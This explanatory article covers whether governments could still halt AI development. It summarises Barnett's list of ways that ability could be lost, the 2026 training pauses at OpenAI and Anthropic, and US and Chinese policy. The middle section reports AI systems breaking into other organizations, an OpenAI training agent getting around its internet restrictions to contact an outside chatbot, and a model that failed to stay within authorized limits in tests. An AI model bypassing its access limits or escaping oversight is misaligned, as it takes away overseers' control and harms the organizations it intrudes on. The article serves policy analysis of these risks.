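Governments might decide to wait and stop AI only if it became clearly dangerous. Peter Barnett, who worked on the draft treaty, warns that they may by then have lost the ability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, published in August, identifies 15 ways this could happen and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

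| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Owners find ways to defeat monitoring |
| Training limits | Training methods keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less computation | Developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, releases one, or releases one that acts autonomously | | |
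| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; enforcement is too weak |

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch far smaller groups of chips. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure other countries, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

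Barnett counts a model as "dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly or do enough AI research to help produce a model that could. The deadline for a halt could therefore be much earlier than it seems, since a system that only writes code and runs experiments may not look like a threat.

If smugglers scattered chips around the world, developers could use them to train AI across many small sites. Governments could respond by lowering the number of chips people may keep unmonitored, or by asking internet companies to look for suspicious traffic, but either step would make monitoring more intrusive. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the upper end, the four-year project on 16 chips would take about 24 days if it started a year later.

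Nobody knows when governments will reach the point of no return, so Barnett recommends acting early. That advice is hard to test, because people could give it at any time before that point. His list also covers which changes would be hard to undo, but not how likely they are. Still, some precautions would be worthwhile even if his fears are exaggerated. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, so a government can start keeping records of chips now without deciding whether to stop AI development.

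Supporters of steering also have a reason to want those records. Barnett points out that slowing AI, or requiring particular safety methods, takes largely the same monitoring as halting it. If governments can't see who is training powerful models, they can't confirm that anyone is following the rules. An alternative such as making companies pay for harm afterward would need less monitoring but offer less assurance.

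### What companies stopped in 2026

AI companies had often said that competition prevented them from slowing down. In the summer of 2026, two leading companies stopped some of their work anyway, after their systems broke into other organizations.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
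| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, according to its post of 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |

In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training rewards its successful attempts. The August dates for OpenAI come from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and also halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models.

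OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work on its most capable models, giving a condition for resuming instead of a date. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

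On 12 September, between these pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, also supported slowing down.

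Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI's pause became public. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 the week before. The release dates don't show what the companies were training at the time, but the industry as a whole had not stopped launching more capable models. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

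The pauses show that a company in a race can slow down, but not that it can do so for long. The completed pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI began rolling out its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, soon after the August pauses. The companies also had their own reasons to stop, since agents that escape their limits can expose a company to lawsuits and investigations. A long pause to prevent a danger that nobody had yet seen would be a harder test.

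Outsiders also have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they stopped. Competitors might be more willing to join a pause if they could confirm it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help them do so, as could the monitoring in MIRI's draft, which would cover companies that never volunteered.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government has refused to slow AI. By mid-September, President Donald Trump had rejected guardrails, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

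On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and its measures would not limit how fast a company could develop AI. Trump's position makes an early halt unlikely, although American policy on autonomous weapons has reversed once since 2023.

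The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject. The two leaders met again during the week of the Geneva conference. Antena 3 reports that American officials said the leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but the United States still resisted a binding treaty.

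China abstained in October, but the Guardian counted it among the states in Geneva that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that this ambiguity is deliberate. China says it favors a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which lets it appear cooperative without saying when it would sign.

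An incident channel is the kind of modest first step Scher and colleagues had in mind for their staged treaty. It could help prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The later stages would require each country to let the other's inspectors into its data centers, but neither the channel nor the dialogue, as the two governments announced them, includes inspections.
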